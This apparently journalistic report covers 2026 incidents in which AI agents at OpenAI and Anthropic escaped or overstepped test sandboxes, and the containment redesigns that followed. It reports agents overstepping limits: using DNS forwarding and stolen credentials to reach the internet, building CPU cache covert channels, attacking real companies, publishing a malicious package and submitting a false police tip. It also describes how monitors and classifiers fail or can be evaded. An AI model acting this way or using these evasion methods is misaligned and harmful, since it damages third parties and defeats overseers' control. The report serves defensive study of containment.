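The code runs in virtual machines, and two independent layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. If one layer has a mistake, the other should still work. But two layers would not have helped in July if both had allowed access to Artifactory, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact.

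Workloads and compromised services must also be unable to change their own boundary. This requirement responds to July 19, when agents with stolen cloud credentials created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. Outbound rules on the sandboxes could not have prevented this, because the agents created a new way in through the cloud provider's management system.

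The changes delayed training and required more computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated in August that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

### The September failure

The new boundary failed on September 20. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes a training task in which an agent had to identify a blogger from clues. The search tool returned nothing useful, and the network blocked direct connections to search engines. The agent then found that the environment's DNS service, which translates site names into addresses, forwarded queries to the outside, and it used this to question a public chatbot.

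This was another case of transitive egress, through a service so basic that operators easily overlook it. METR's Hawk platform blocks such lookups by default, which would have closed this route.

Monitoring worked better than it had in July. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until staff canceled it by hand. OpenAI then limited DNS queries to approved names and record types, added blocks in two independent layers, and paused training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed that work on October 1, after eleven days, without the model involved in the breach.

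### Tests of the new boundary

By October, OpenAI had extended the ban on live internet access to all training of its most advanced, or "frontier", models and to most evaluation. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on October 23, describes an "offline world" that replaces the live web. Agents still have browsers and coding tools, but the pages they visit are stored copies, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

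OpenAI red-teamed the new environment, attacking its own defenses to find weaknesses. Teams of its most capable models tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries and communicate between isolated sandboxes. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, the models worked on separate copies of the research infrastructure and had its source code and configuration. Some tests began with an agent already in full control of its host machine, to find out whether the outer layers of defense could contain it on their own. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens.

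The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines. They also communicated without a network or shared files, through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that virtual machines on one host share. One agent changed what the cache held, and the other read the signal from how long its own data took to load. Other channels used the timing of shared storage, competition for processor time, and a store of certificates in the offline web. Most of these channels were slow, and in most tests OpenAI had told the agents which channel to try or how to signal. Removing a shared package server therefore closes the easiest channel between agents, but any hardware they share may provide another. Running unrelated tasks on separate machines would close the hardware channels but require considerably more computers.

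OpenAI also kept some outside connections, for metrics, logging and authentication. After the July incident, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such tests belong in an environment with no internet connection. OpenAI has moved closer to that. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that its red-team agents discovered vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", referring to services that gave limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened the network rules. Running the logging and authentication services inside the closed network would remove some of these routes, but staff would still need a way to operate the runs and read the results.

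ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a weaker result than finding no route, because containment then depends partly on monitoring and on a shutdown mechanism that had failed in September.

Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes. No outside group has published a full audit of the new environment.

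OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) reports that the main parts of the redesign are in place: restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Red-teaming is now continuous, and OpenAI uses the results to help decide whether frontier training may proceed. OpenAI intends to keep that training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not specified what those safeguards would have to achieve.

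## When the boundary was missing: Anthropic's 2026 evaluations

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package server to reach the internet. Nine days after OpenAI announced its involvement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts for those tests described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, so the models had no barrier to get past.

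### Seven runs on the open internet

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, which builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

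That review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It relied on AI agents to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

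| Model | How it came to attack a real system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally disabled its intended target | Administrator access to a third party's machine |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had the same name as a real company | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of production data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company to install it | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model entered a security company's database |
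| Internal research model | It could not reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

The January model tried eight times to end its task before it attacked anyone, but it had no working way to stop, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

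Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person to step in if a monitor had raised an alarm. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. The first two organizations it reached had not noticed the break-ins either.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one partner built all four tests. That fairly describes where the fault lay, but Anthropic itself could have tested the connection before starting the runs.

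### Stating a boundary and enforcing one

The prompt's statement about internet access was false. It also made the open connection more dangerous, because a model that believed the statement had reason to treat every real website as part of the exercise. A default-deny firewall would have made the statement true. A startup probe like Arctic-SWE's, pointed at an ordinary public server, would have revealed the open connection before the model ran its first command.

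Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. The prompts in the four incidents did not specify which systems the models could attack.

Instructions are also less consistent than a proxy, which applies the same rules to every request. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to leave alone any system the task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

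In another test, Anthropic inserted a proxy-style log line identifying the host as a live machine on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A real boundary proxy could supply such notices because it can identify where each connection goes. They would be useful alongside a block, though a poor substitute for it.

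Without a notice, a model may have trouble telling a real site from a simulated one. Mythos 5 decided that it was in a simulation partly because it did not recognize the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections. Certificates help even less behind a proxy that intercepts TLS, because the proxy replaces the real ones.

Exercise designers can reduce the confusion by giving fictional companies addresses with endings such as .test or .example. Internet standards reserve these endings, so no real business can have the same address.

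### How much the open connection explains

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. By September, it had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It said the models had shown both biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify a course of action, and recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm.

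Much of the evidence comes from the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed individual tool results from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1%.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with extra evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed near 45%. Only the explicit notice about a live host reduced the attacks. Weakening the model's mistaken belief did not, so that belief was probably not the whole cause.

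Anthropic edited the transcripts used in these replays, and other language models graded many of the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue in replays with clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model stopped, but that may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

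Anthropic also looked for causes in training. It experimentally trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems more than Anthropic's production models did. This shows that flawed environments can produce such behavior, but not that they did so here. Anthropic found no definite root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and such reasoning did not become more common over time in the training runs it examined.

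Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. This is convincing because every attack depended on a connection that the tests did not need. Once the models had reached real systems through that connection, their reasoning and recklessness explain what they did there.

The distinction matters most when a test needs the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online after researchers deliberately gave it internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model did not escape its sandbox and that the institute found no harm from its actions. Fixing a network setting could not have prevented them, because the network was working as the researchers intended.

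### Unintended actions on permitted sites

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in which agents used web access in unintended ways, during a wider range of evaluations and its staff's own use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade a limit in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

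One incident involved the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip whose sender claimed to remember someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the department's Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

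Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model's instructions forbade creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but not submitting forms in general. An allowlist of sites that included the police site so that the agent could read the page would also have let the tip through. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents states that a network permission covers the whole destination, not just the operation the customer expects.

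In another evaluation, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. Haiku 4.5 also submitted real forms, even though it was told to stop before the final step, because it expected one more confirmation page.

### Limiting what an agent can do to a website

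Developers can restrict actions on a permitted site in several ways, each of which interferes with some legitimate tasks:

| Control | What it breaks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Logins, many searches, and pages that load data with POST | Links that change something when opened; reading restricted data |
| Rules for particular methods and forms | Unfamiliar sites, and known sites after a redesign | A permitted form with false or harmful contents |
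| Human approval | Long unattended runs and large training jobs | A tired reviewer approves a bad request |
| Cached copies | Current information, pages nobody stored, and tools that run on the site's server | The agent goes to the live site if it can still reach it |

A proxy usually enforces read-only access by allowing GET requests and refusing methods such as POST. Such a proxy would probably have stopped the police tip, since contact forms normally use POST.

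Web standards define GET as a method for reading, but sites can break that convention. On some sites, opening a link confirms a subscription, cancels a booking or deletes an item. Some link shorteners also create a new link in response to a GET request. A proxy that sees only the method and address may be unable to tell such a link from an ordinary page, so a read-only rule reduces changes but may not prevent them all.

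Reading data can also be unauthorized. Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, then used them to query the map's server for data that normally costs money. These queries could look like the map's own traffic to a proxy. Removing the tokens from requests would stop the queries but also break the map for an agent using it properly.

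Rules for particular forms are more precise. Like the method and path rules at General Reasoning, they could allow a site's search form but block its contact form. However, someone has to study each site in advance, which is impossible when an evaluation uses randomly chosen pages. It may also be impossible to tell from the request whether a button opens a confirmation page or completes the submission, since that depends on the site.

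A person could make these decisions case by case, and anyone who read the invented homicide tip would probably have rejected it. But the number of requests makes this difficult. If 10,000 runs each submit three forms and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each form, the reviews take 250 hours. According to Exame, Anthropic also acknowledges that people pay less attention when they are constantly asked for approval.

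Cached copies protect outside sites best, because no request reaches them. OpenAI chose this approach for its frontier training. But a stored page cannot run the programs on a site's server. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's public tool for calculations. When the tool returned an error, the model exploited a flaw in a script on the server to finish them. A stored copy would have prevented both the exploit and the legitimate calculation. A copy also protects the real site only while the model stays on the copy, as the practice government form showed.

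The link shorteners exposed a weakness in where Anthropic checked requests. Some of its fetch tools limit the length of web addresses to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, in which a request carries hidden commands to a server. A shortener replaces a long address with a short one that redirects to it. If a tool checks only the address that the agent supplies, the short one passes. A proxy that checks each request, including those that follow a redirect, can also apply the limit to the long address.

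### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a hardened sandbox without internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should be kept outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

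Evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape. They should check that each task has a solution, because agents that cannot reach a target often look for one elsewhere. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator decide case by case whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope. Anthropic follows the same practices internally.

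For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can stop dangerous commands that a proxy would miss because they never use the network. But the classifier can misjudge whether an action is dangerous.

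One of Anthropic's other monitors reviews transcripts afterward, including the model's reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A rule that blocks connections to public addresses applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

Using a classifier during training can also teach the model to evade it. Suppose two attempts leave the sandbox to find an answer. The classifier stops one, which scores 0, and misses the other, which scores 1. The next update favors whatever helped the second attempt avoid detection. Anthropic modified the training version of its classifier to avoid encouraging evasion, but did not explain the modification in its August account. Excluding the stopped attempt from training would remove the penalty for being caught, but the successful escape would still earn a reward.

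Anthropic tested several safeguards against the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, according to the September assessment. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that screen autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's automatic detection and blocking tools stopped all of the October cases. These tests are favorable because Anthropic already knew about the incidents, and they do not measure how often the tools would miss a new kind of action or stop a harmless one.

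On November 24, Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful resources placed outside the permitted area. Exame reports that Mythos 5 misused these resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rates for the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 were between 0.6% and 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to cross the boundary.

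The models ran without their usual product safeguards, and the rates do not predict how often misuse happens in ordinary use. Newer models did much better, but at the newest models' rates, 10,000 runs of similar scenarios would include 60 to 160 cases of misuse, so the network still has to block it.

By August 31, Anthropic had resumed internal and external cyber evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning it had paused. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff could review them or a newer classifier was ready. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. It also ended some evaluations that used public websites or moved them offline. The suspension will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. As of early December, it had not announced that live access had resumed.
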